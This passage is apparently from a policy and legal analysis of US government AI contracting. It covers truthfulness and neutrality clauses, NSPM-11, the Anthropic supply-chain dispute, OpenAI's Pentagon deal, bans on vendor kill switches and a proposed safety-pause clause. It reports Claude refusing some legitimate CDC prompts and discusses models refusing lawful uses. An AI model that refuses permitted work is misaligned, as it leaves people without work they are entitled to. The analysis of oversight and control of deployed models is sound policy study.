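The A-12 opinion suggests a partial solution. If the government has two grounds for default and secrets affect the defense to only one, a court can still decide the other. The Army could therefore require the vendor to pass both a classified test and a separate test on images the Army is willing to show in court. If the model failed the second test, the Army would have a ground for default that it could prove openly.

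## Termination over a model's outputs or a vendor's policies

Since July 2025 the US government has adopted termination rules specifically for AI. Most concern whether a model is truthful and politically neutral, one concerns how the vendor has behaved toward the government, and together they have little to do with measured reliability.

The rules on outputs apply mainly to large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots, so they probably wouldn't cover the Army's vehicle-finding model. Suppose the Army also pays $24 million a year for a chatbot that answers soldiers' questions about pay and benefits.

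### From an executive order to a contract term

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which restricts agencies to LLMs that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it not to slant answers toward an ideology. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

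The order also requires a contract term that charges the vendor for decommissioning costs if an agency terminates for noncompliance after giving the vendor a reasonable time to cure. For the Army's chatbot, these costs might include disconnecting it, retrieving the data and reworking the software around it. The government could probably claim some of these costs as ordinary damages after a default, but with an explicit term it would not have to argue that it can.

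The White House budget office filled in the details that December. In memorandum M-26-04, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, required agencies to put terms on the principles into every new LLM solicitation. Where practicable, they should also add them to existing contracts, at the latest before exercising an option to extend. Agencies must ask each vendor for at least four things:

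- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card that summarizes training, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

For riskier uses, an agency may also ask for the model's standing instructions, a description of what its filters block, and the methods and results of bias tests. It may ask about training done abroad and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators. Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights.

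The memorandum then advises agencies to label the documentation requirements "material to eligibility and payment under the contract", to support termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct noncompliance. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) points out that the guidance does not prohibit any particular model, so the easiest default to prove is a missing document. A vendor that delivers an honest model card with a poor bias score has met the documentation requirement, though it may still have broken a separate promise about the model's outputs.

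Order 14319 allowed exceptions for national security systems, and M-26-04 exempts them but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. Under federal law, these systems include classified networks, weapons, intelligence systems, and command and control. Routine payroll and personnel software generally does not count, so M-26-04 covers the Army's pay chatbot but not a model that helps plan strikes. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, though a term already in a contract would presumably outlast it.

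### The Pentagon's templates

The Pentagon issued its own instructions on October 20, 2026, seven months after the budget office's deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies. As Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports, contracting policy chief John Tenaglia told the services and defense agencies that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory. Tenaglia's memo came with three templates:

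- a form on which the office that needs the AI selects the documents it wants
- solicitation language that instructs vendors which documents to provide
- contract language for the statement of work

Military buyers may tailor the wording to the risk. The templates implement M-26-04, so its exemption for national security systems presumably carries over, but a buyer could opt in. Prototype OTs are a harder case because M-26-04 covers the "procurement" of LLMs, and these agreements are not legally procurement contracts.

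A separate Pentagon policy may apply to some of the exempt systems. According to McCarter & English's *Flag On The Field* (2026), the department's January 2026 AI strategy ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a primary procurement criterion. A vendor could lose an award by failing a benchmark, but the failure would not justify a later termination unless the contract included the benchmark.

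The Department of Energy, which builds the country's nuclear warheads, has published a complete clause under M-26-04. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) makes compliance with the principles and the documentation terms a condition of acceptance and payment. If the government reasonably determines that a vendor has materially failed to comply, it may send a written notice with a period for correction. If the vendor does not fix the problem, the department may withhold payment for the affected work, suspend functions of the system, record the failure in the vendor's performance history, or terminate under the contract's other terms.

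This clause goes further than M-26-04 because it makes the outputs themselves a condition of payment. But on accuracy, the vendor warrants only that it has "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers, so a wrong answer does not by itself breach the warranty. The department also excluded national security systems and the contracts under which companies run its laboratories, so the clause does not cover most nuclear weapons work.

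### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies, including the military, can order from. GSA published two drafts of its clause 552.239-7001 in 2026 before adopting it.

| | March draft | June revision | Version in force since October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI systems generally | LLMs that process government data | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
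| Duty on truthfulness and bias | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the principles | Ensure that it follows them | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension of use | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | The same | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | All reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

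The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let the government run automated tests on the deployed model at any time, using its own benchmarks. The tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chose. The government did not have to show the vendor the questions, data or method. A vendor could therefore lose its contract, and have to pay for its product's removal, because of a test it could not check.

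The June revision made the termination terms fairer. The government would have to disclose its basis for a termination, and the vendor would owe decommissioning costs only if it had first received a specific written notice and failed to fix the problem (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). But the revision was stricter on bias, because a contractor could no longer defend itself by showing that it had made commercial efforts (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

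The two law firms also disagree about whether the June draft kept the March draft's ban on models refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Letson and colleagues list the ban among the terms that survived, while Pullin and colleagues report that GSA removed it. If specialists could not agree on whether the ban remained, a contracting officer would have had trouble terminating a vendor for default for violating it.

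GSA received more than 75 comments on its revised AI clause over the summer. Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform company responsible for every aspect of another company's model (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no independent authority to impose one across the government. Nvidia objected that publishers of open models, who may never see government data, could not meet the obligations and would be shut out. PSC, a contractors' association, welcomed several changes but wanted a phased timetable (PSC, 2026).

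GSA then adopted a milder version as a class deviation, ahead of formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed most references to the unbiased AI principles. The government kept its right to test the model, and vendors must report within seven days any material change that materially weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts, and GSA planned to include it in a November 6 update of its main catalog of contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

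If the Army ordered its chatbot through GSA, the 25 percent cap would be $6 million. If removing the chatbot cost $8 million, the Army would pay the remaining $2 million. Suspension would immediately stop the vendor's revenue from the Army if the Army paid by use, but not if it had prepaid for a subscription. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic to offer a 40 percent discount on pay-as-you-go use with no minimum purchase.

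The clause does not apply to contracts the Army signs itself, the Pentagon's other transaction agreements with frontier developers, or models inside products the Army buys directly from Palantir. It therefore does not cover many of the most consequential military uses of AI.

### Termination for a pattern of conduct

Section 3(b) of NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, applies to many of the systems that M-26-04 exempts. In it, the White House directs the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to order, "to the maximum extent permissible by law", the termination of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Officials may terminate for default or convenience.

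This table shows which rules would probably apply to four military purchases:

| Purchase | M-26-04 and the Pentagon templates | GSA clause | NSPM-11 section 3(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay chatbot ordered through GSA | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Pay chatbot under the Army's own contract | Yes | No | Probably not |
| LLM for intelligence analysts on a classified network, under the Army's own contract | Encouraged | No | Yes |
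| The same LLM inside a prime contractor's product | Encouraged | No | Yes, including the subcontractor |

The memorandum does not define a pattern or state how many incidents make one. The policies cover many subjects and are addressed to agencies, not companies. Agencies must adopt AI quickly, use diverse suppliers, ensure that systems are reliable and controllable, and prevent vendors from disabling systems that troops depend on. They must also avoid censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. In principle, a company that repeatedly supplied models that failed to stop on command could meet the description. But the Council on Foreign Relations reads the provision as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, and notes that many see it as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic.

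Section 3(b) also covers contracts on which such a company is a subcontractor. An official would have to act through the prime contractor to end one. If the Army pays $50 million for an intelligence platform and the disfavored model accounts for $5 million of it, the Army could terminate just that part for convenience. The prime contractor would then need a replacement model, and the Army would probably have to pay for the switch, since the prime contractor did nothing wrong.

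Agency heads may grant waivers of up to one year when national security requires it, for example to keep an essential system running, test a model or share intelligence about threats. They must report each waiver to two White House officials within 30 days. The text does not address renewal. A one-year limit makes more sense if the agency spends the year qualifying a second model.

### Can a policy disagreement be a default?

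A vendor that disagrees with the government over policy is in default only if it has also broken its contract. A president can direct officials by memorandum, but the memorandum does not add obligations to contracts that companies have already signed. For example, if the contract for the Army's intelligence model included the vendor's ban on domestic surveillance, the vendor would not default by enforcing that ban.

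- If the Army asks the vendor to drop the ban and it refuses, the vendor is following the contract.
- If the contract instead guarantees "any lawful use" and the vendor blocks a lawful use, it is in breach, and default is possible after the usual notice.
- If the vendor criticizes the Pentagon in public or withholds a different model from another agency, it has not breached this contract, however much the conduct looks like a pattern.

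Courts upheld the A-12 default termination despite a defense secretary's pressure because the decision was related to performance. An official who terminated a compliant vendor for default over its public positions could not show that connection, and a board of contract appeals would probably convert the default into a termination for convenience.

Officials can instead terminate for convenience from the start. A company could still argue retaliation, because the Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that the First Amendment protects government contractors from termination for speech on public issues. In many cases, it is easier for officials to insist on new terms before they renew. Under M-26-04, agencies are to modify contracts before they exercise an option. A vendor that refuses the new terms is not in default, but it may lose the remaining years.

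Disputes about outputs are less clear. Suppose the Army decides that its chatbot gave a partisan answer about military pay, but the vendor insists the answer was accurate and refuses to change it. The Army can treat this as a refusal to take corrective action. On appeal, however, the Army would have to prove that the answer violated the contract, and tribunals often read ambiguous wording against the party that drafted it. A vague standard is therefore poor support for a default termination. It is more useful to an official who wants to pressure a vendor privately, because the vendor cannot be sure what would satisfy the official and may give way.

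### When a "material" term leads to a fraud claim

Calling a term material can expose the vendor to liability under the False Claims Act as well as termination. The Act applies when a company knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or a false statement that supports one, and the falsehood is material to the payment. An invoice can be a false claim if it misleadingly implies that the company has met a requirement. "Knowingly" covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, but not honest mistakes.

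Suppose the chatbot's vendor invoices the Army $2 million each month, stating each time that the model complies with the contract's bias terms. In April the vendor learns that an update has failed its own bias tests, but it keeps making the same statement through December. If a court found that the service was worth 25 percent less than the Army paid, the loss over those nine months would be $4.5 million. Under the Act, the vendor would owe three times that, $13.5 million, plus a penalty for each false claim. A whistleblower inside the company could bring the case and keep a share of the money recovered.

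M-26-04 requires agencies to give users a way to report violations. Once a vendor has received such reports, it is easier to prove that the vendor knew about the violations. McCarter & English warns that the reports could increase a contractor's exposure.

In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), however, the Supreme Court held that calling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant to whether it is material, but not decisive. If the government knows about a violation and pays in full anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. The Army would therefore weaken a later fraud case if it labeled the bias terms material, received failing test results every month and kept paying.

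A vendor that promised to "ensure" neutrality, as in GSA's June draft, could make a false statement by certifying a model that turned out to be biased. Under the current wording, a prosecutor would have to show that the vendor knew its efforts were not reasonable.

### The argument over vague standards

The administration argues that federal employees need tools that give accurate answers and do not promote an ideology. Order 14319 cited models that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, a real defect in a product meant to be factual. For the military, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents NSPM-11 as a way to give troops the most advanced, secure and reliable AI while ensuring that they use it responsibly. The memorandum adds that no company should be able to cut off AI that troops depend on in a conflict. These aims are hard to object to in general terms.

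Critics mostly object to the standards and to who applies them. A coalition including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) argued that GSA's June draft used terms such as "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" without explaining how developers should implement or measure them. The government could then test models against its own benchmarks and decide which developers had failed. The coalition warned that an administration could use this to push developers toward its political positions, and that models might become less accurate as a result.

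The October version answers part of this criticism. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a coalition member, says the shorter text leaves less room for political use but does not eliminate it. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another member, supports testing models for bias but objects to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which could mean different things to different people.

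The critics are right about the wording, but neutrality can be partly measured. Vought mentions tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The Army could ask its chatbot to criticize 400 Republican proposals and 400 comparable Democratic ones, then compare how often it refuses. The test would need a sensible margin, because if each request independently has a 10 percent chance of being refused, chance alone will produce a gap of at least three percentage points about one time in six. The test would also show only whether refusals were even-handed, not whether an answer about a contested war was objective.

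### Using the same structure for reliability

The Energy Department's sequence of notice, cure and escalating remedies would work at least as well for a measured requirement. For the Army's vehicle-finding model, it could look like this:

| Step | Energy Department's clause | Version for the Army's model |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Factual, politically neutral outputs | 99 percent reliability under listed conditions |
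| Evidence | Vendor's evaluations on approved tests, and reports from users | The Army's 473-image test, with one miss allowed |
| Decision | The government "reasonably determines" a material failure | The contracting officer applies the test result |
| Cure | An acceptable corrective plan within a set period | A changed model that passes on fresh images within 60 days |
| If the vendor fails to cure | Withheld payment, suspension, a poor rating or termination | The same |

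The Energy Department asks its officers to include minimum accuracy and performance thresholds in solicitations and contracts. But its clause makes only the unbiased AI principles and the documentation terms material. An officer who wanted to stop payment over a missed accuracy threshold would be safer also making that threshold a condition of payment.

Fraud liability needs more care when a requirement is statistical. If every invoice implied that the system was 99 percent reliable, an honest vendor might worry about fraud claims each time analysts found a few missed trucks. The Army could instead require the vendor to certify narrower facts, such as which version it is running and whether it has reported every failed test, because a lie about either would be easy to identify.

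A contract could apply the same sequence to safety behavior if it named the scenarios and the grading method. GSA's clause lets the government test for safety and requires vendors to report weaker guardrails, but it sets no passing score. An official who sees a bad result can therefore suspend the model immediately but would have trouble proving a default.

A safety term could also conflict with a promise of "any lawful use". Suppose an agent has to refuse actions outside its written authority, and a commander gives it a lawful order that falls outside that authority. The vendor may breach the promise of lawful use if the agent refuses, or fail the safety test if it obeys, so the vendor could face default either way. To avoid this, the contract should state which term takes priority and who can expand the agent's authority.

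## The vendor's power to restrict, change or withdraw a model

A vendor may want to stop the government from using its model, either because it thinks the use is unlawful or unsafe or because it has found a dangerous fault. Suppose the Army licenses a large language model for its intelligence analysts, and the vendor comes to believe that they are using it to build files on American citizens. It might have any of these powers:

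| Power | Example | Does it stop the use? | Risk to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use restriction in the contract | The contract bans domestic surveillance | Not by itself | Little, if the government agreed to it |
| Refusal built into the model | The model declines to compile a file on an American | Yes, unless an analyst gets around it by rewording the request | Breach, if the contract promises any lawful use |
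| Suspension of service | The vendor blocks the Army's account | Yes, along with every other use | Breach, unless the contract allows it |
| Termination by the vendor | The vendor ends the agreement | Only from the end date onward | Breach, unless the contract gives the vendor that right |

Built-in refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

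### The duty to keep working

Under a FAR contract, a vendor that objects to how its model is being used generally has to file a claim and keep the model running until the dispute is over. If analysts have used the model to build 10,000 files by the time a board rules for the vendor, an award of money will not remove those files.

The vendor could argue that a promise of "any lawful use" does not cover unlawful use, so blocking the analysts would not breach the contract. But if a board later disagreed and found the files lawful, the Army could treat the refusal as a default and charge the vendor for a replacement.

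An AI company's usual commercial license may let it suspend customers who break its usage policy, and the Army may accept that license under FAR Part 12. The disputes paragraph stays in the contract, however, so the vendor could have both a right to suspend and a duty to continue. The contract should state which prevails.

By default, an other transaction (OT) agreement does not require the vendor to keep performing during a dispute, because the Contract Disputes Act does not apply. The parties can add that requirement, let the vendor suspend service after 30 days' notice, or leave the matter open. If the model reaches the Army inside another company's product, the private agreement between the developer and the prime contractor may let the developer cut off the prime contractor, which would still owe the Army a working product.

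Even an explicit right to terminate may be hard to use. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude. If Anthropic had told them to stop using it, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

### "Any lawful use" and the break with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or block a banned use.

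On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by July 8). Anthropic had been discussing such a term with the department since the fall. It agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI makes possible.

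Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, had a more practical complaint. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander could hardly accept that in the middle of an operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

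On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation would imply that the company endangers national security, while use of the Act would imply that it is essential to it.

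Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, though government lawyers later conceded that the ban had no statutory basis. Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

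The dispute was not about the quality of Claude's work. Hegseth had praised its "exquisite capabilities" in the February meeting, and according to Anthropic's evidence, government customers had given only positive feedback on its performance. The process was also much faster than a termination for default. A vendor that breaks a term other than a deadline gets at least ten days to correct the breach, whereas Anthropic had three days to accept a new term.

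### Two statutes and two results

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude risky suppliers from national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, may review decisions under it.

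| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest conduct covered | To "subvert" a system | To "manipulate" a product |
| First ruling | Preliminary injunction for Anthropic, March 26 | Request to suspend the designation denied, April 8 |
| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27 | Designation upheld 2–1, September 25 |
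| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | The department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice first | Notice afterward was enough |

The March injunction left the § 4713 designation in force, according to *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, a guide to the designations by the law firm A&O Shearman. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

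In August Judge Rita Lin held that § 3252 concerns covert acts, not a company's openly stated position on contract terms. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during combat, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement rather than patch it like ordinary software. The department and its cloud providers test the replacement before the department approves it.

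The D.C. Circuit majority considered Anthropic's replacement of older models with new versions. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the opinion by the news site Bot Mutiny, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the majority held that this could count as manipulation even if the company's motives were good. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the statute as covering deceptive, subversive acts rather than a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

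The majority's concern about new versions was reasonable, because tests can miss a rare refusal. If a model refuses one request in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing a refusal. They may never see a refusal on a subject they didn't think to test. But this is true of every vendor's model, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

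The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, so the two readings of the law are compatible. The courts disagree more directly about why Hegseth acted. In his memo, Michael listed Anthropic's statements to the press among the reasons the company's risk level had risen, which supports Lin's finding of retaliation. But Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term, and Anthropic could apparently have avoided the designation by accepting that term.

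The department can exclude Claude while the § 4713 designation stands. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

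If the ruling survives, it will affect how vendors negotiate safety terms. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling undermines vendors' freedom to set contract terms. On the majority's reading, the secretary could designate a vendor a supply-chain risk because its contract lets it suspend an unsafe model. The secretary could do this without a failed test, and the vendor might get no chance to respond until after the designation.

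Defenders of the designation argue that the military has to be able to rely on its suppliers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a company supplying a critical system while reserving control over lawful military uses. His objection is a good reason to buy from someone else, but the government had ordinary ways to do that. According to an analysis in Lawfare, officials could have told prime contractors on specific contracts not to use Anthropic, or sought to debar it under the proper statutes. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help move the department off Claude.

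### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after Hegseth's announcement. The terms published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* let the department use the model "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI provides the model only through the cloud and runs its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers (filters that flag or block prohibited uses) that it can update.

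Anthropic set firmer limits than OpenAI but had no technical means to enforce them once the model was deployed, whereas OpenAI kept the means to block a use. If the department had worried only about a vendor's ability to interfere with a working system, OpenAI's arrangement should have troubled it more than Anthropic's. OpenAI's acceptance of the department's wording was probably the important difference. Tillipman argues that this wording leaves the government to interpret what the law allows.

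In early March, after a public backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment to its Pentagon deal that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reports that the ban also covers deliberate tracking with commercially purchased personal data, and that serving intelligence agencies such as the NSA would require a further modification. Tillipman warns that, because of the word "intentionally", the ban may not cover information about Americans that the model produces during another task.

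Another weakness, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), is that the department could change the policies the agreement refers to. OpenAI says the contract ties those references to laws and policies as they exist today, but outsiders would need the full contract to assess whether the wording achieves this. It is also unclear what happens if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", which suggests that the company would be reluctant to insist on the block.

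Through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, The Intercept (2026) obtained some of the Pentagon's prototype contracts with AI companies, including one for OpenAI's work on classified networks. In September it was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents. One heavily redacted document calls for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept that this was an early draft, that it had rejected the language, and that the final agreement does not include it. But the records request covered only final, signed contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft.

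The disagreement matters because a refusal rate is a performance measure. Suppose a contract allowed at most one refusal per 1,000 lawful requests, and the model declined three of 1,000 because its safety training worked as intended. The vendor would miss the threshold and might lose money. A contract that uses this metric should list the refusals that both sides want and leave them out of the count.

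OpenAI says it may terminate its defense contract if the government violates the terms, according to BestHub's *OpenAI Discloses Defense Contract Red Lines and Its Exit Strategy*, a secondhand account. The practical value of that right depends on the notice period, who decides whether a violation has occurred, and whether OpenAI may stop service during a dispute.

### The rule against disabling a model

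Section 2(c) of NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to do this through contract clauses "or other means", and the threat of termination under section 3(b) gives vendors a reason to agree to the clauses.

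The White House text allows two readings. The words about approval may apply to every verb, so that a vendor could disable a model if the government agreed, or only to modification, so that no vendor could have the power to disable a model at all. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a White House fact sheet, supports the first reading. But it omits the word "materially", so as worded even a minor patch would need approval. A contract should state whether the vendor may disable a model with government approval and whether minor changes need approval.

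The word "capability" also makes the rule hard to meet. A vendor that runs a model on its own servers can switch the model off, whatever it has promised. A clause can make doing so a breach of contract, but the vendor loses the ability only if the government or another company controls the copy in use. OpenAI's cloud service, as the company describes it, would probably fail a strict version of the rule. Claude would have come closer to passing, because Anthropic could not access it after deployment.

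The operational case for banning "kill switches" is strong. A unit that plans a route with a model's help could be in serious trouble if it loses access to the model halfway. An enemy who stole the vendor's credentials could also shut the model off. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, a former NSA official, stresses that the government depends on technology it did not build and cannot easily give up. The ban gives the government some control over the suppliers of that technology.

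But an unqualified ban could keep a model with a known defect in service. A vendor sees failures across all its customers and may discover a fault before any soldier notices it. The memorandum calls for controllable systems but doesn't specify who should take corrective action.

### A bus that looks like a missile launcher

Suppose the Army's vehicle-finding model also labels vehicles as civilian or military. At 2 a.m. the vendor discovers that version 8, which the Army is using, labels some buses as missile launchers when the sun is low. Version 7 does not have this fault, and a corrected version 9 will take 24 hours to build and test.

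To compare the responses, count the serious errors that reach commanders over those 24 hours. Assume one error an hour with version 7, and five an hour with no model, because analysts working by hand miss real launchers. Then

errors = (version 8's hourly rate × hours it stays on) + (5 × hours with no model) + (1 × hours on version 7)

The vendor doesn't yet know how bad the fault is. Version 8 might make one error an hour, as version 7 does, or it might make three or 40.

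| Response | False alarm | Minor fault | Grave fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor shuts the model down until version 9 is ready | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Both sides must approve a return to version 7, which takes 8 hours | 24 | 40 | 336 |
| An Army duty officer switches to version 7 within 1 hour | 24 | 26 | 63 |
| The vendor pauses the model, and the officer switches to version 7 within 1 hour | 28 | 28 | 28 |

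An immediate shutdown does more harm than a minor fault, because the Army loses a useful tool for a whole day. Joint approval is tolerable for a minor fault but works terribly when the fault is grave. Rollback by the Army works well in most cases, and it leaves the decision with someone who knows what the troops are doing. Adding a short pause causes at most four extra errors, and it prevents 35 if the fault is grave.

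The pause is even more valuable when the duty officer is slow to respond. If the response takes eight hours, a grave fault causes 336 errors with rollback alone, compared with 56 if the vendor has paused the model. But with a minor fault, the pause would raise the total from 40 to 56. The vendor should therefore pause first only when its evidence points to a grave fault.

These totals count all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. Mistaking a bus for a launcher could kill the passengers, and missing a launcher could kill soldiers. A sudden pause could also be dangerous if the model were guiding a drone in flight, so the drone would need a safe fallback, such as returning control to its operator. If version 7 had the same fault, the Army might do best to keep version 8 running but ignore its labels when the sun is low.

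### A limited safety pause

A contract could give the vendor a narrow power to pause the model and keep the final decision with the Army. It might include these terms:

- The vendor reports a dangerous defect to an Army duty officer within an hour of finding it, at any time of day.
- The Army keeps the last approved version ready on its own system, with a license to run it.
- The vendor may pause only the affected function, and only if it has evidence of a grave defect and the officer has not responded within 15 minutes.
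- A commander may turn the function back on after reading the warning, and the system records that decision.
- A pause in good faith is not a default, but a pause over a policy disagreement is.

These terms could satisfy section 2(c) if its approval wording applies to every verb, because the Army would be approving certain pauses in advance. On the stricter reading, the Army would have to control the switch itself and keep enough staff on the duty desk to use the switch quickly. Under either reading, reporting a defect should not automatically cost the vendor money, because the vendor would then have a reason to delay the report.

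The last term in the list is the hardest to apply, because a policy disagreement can also be a disagreement about reliability. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarizes the dispute in those terms. Anthropic said Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous weapons, and the department said that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe.

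A performance condition could narrow that disagreement. The contract could bar a model from choosing targets by itself until it passed a test both sides had agreed on, and then lift the restriction automatically. The test would be hard to design, since no practical number of trials can show that catastrophic errors are rare enough. A performance condition would not help with mass surveillance, where a more accurate model could strengthen the objection.

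## Restricting dividends and stock buybacks during underperformance

Withholds and terminations affect only what a vendor earns from the government. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to go further and stop underperforming contractors from paying their shareholders, which companies do mainly through dividends and buybacks (purchases of their own stock). Supporters argue that a contractor behind on its work should spend the money on catching up.

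### Executive Order 14372

The White House's *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting*, the text of the order, opens with what looks like an immediate ban. Contractors may not pay dividends or buy back stock until they can produce "a superior product, on time and on budget". But that sentence belongs to the statement of purpose, and the operative sections set out a narrower procedure:

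1. The Secretary of War had 30 days, until February 6, to start identifying contractors for critical weapons, supplies and equipment that are underperforming, investing too little of their own capital, giving government contracts too little priority or producing too slowly. A contractor counts only if it also bought back stock or made a distribution during that time.
2. The Secretary sends the contractor a notice that describes the problem.
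3. Where the law permits, the contractor has 15 days to submit a remediation plan that its board has approved.
4. If the Secretary finds the plan insufficient, or the two sides cannot agree within the 15 days, the Secretary may take immediate action.

For that last step, the order lists any voluntary agreement with the contractor, the ordinary remedies in the FAR and DFARS, and the Defense Production Act, which among other things lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. With an AI vendor, officials might use the Act to get the Army's requests processed first when servers are short. Whether they could use it to stop a dividend is much less clear. The Secretary must also consider the contractor's finances and the viability of its programs.

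Like the ten days of a cure notice, 15 days is rarely enough to retrain a model, so the Secretary would be judging a promise to fix the model before the work is done.

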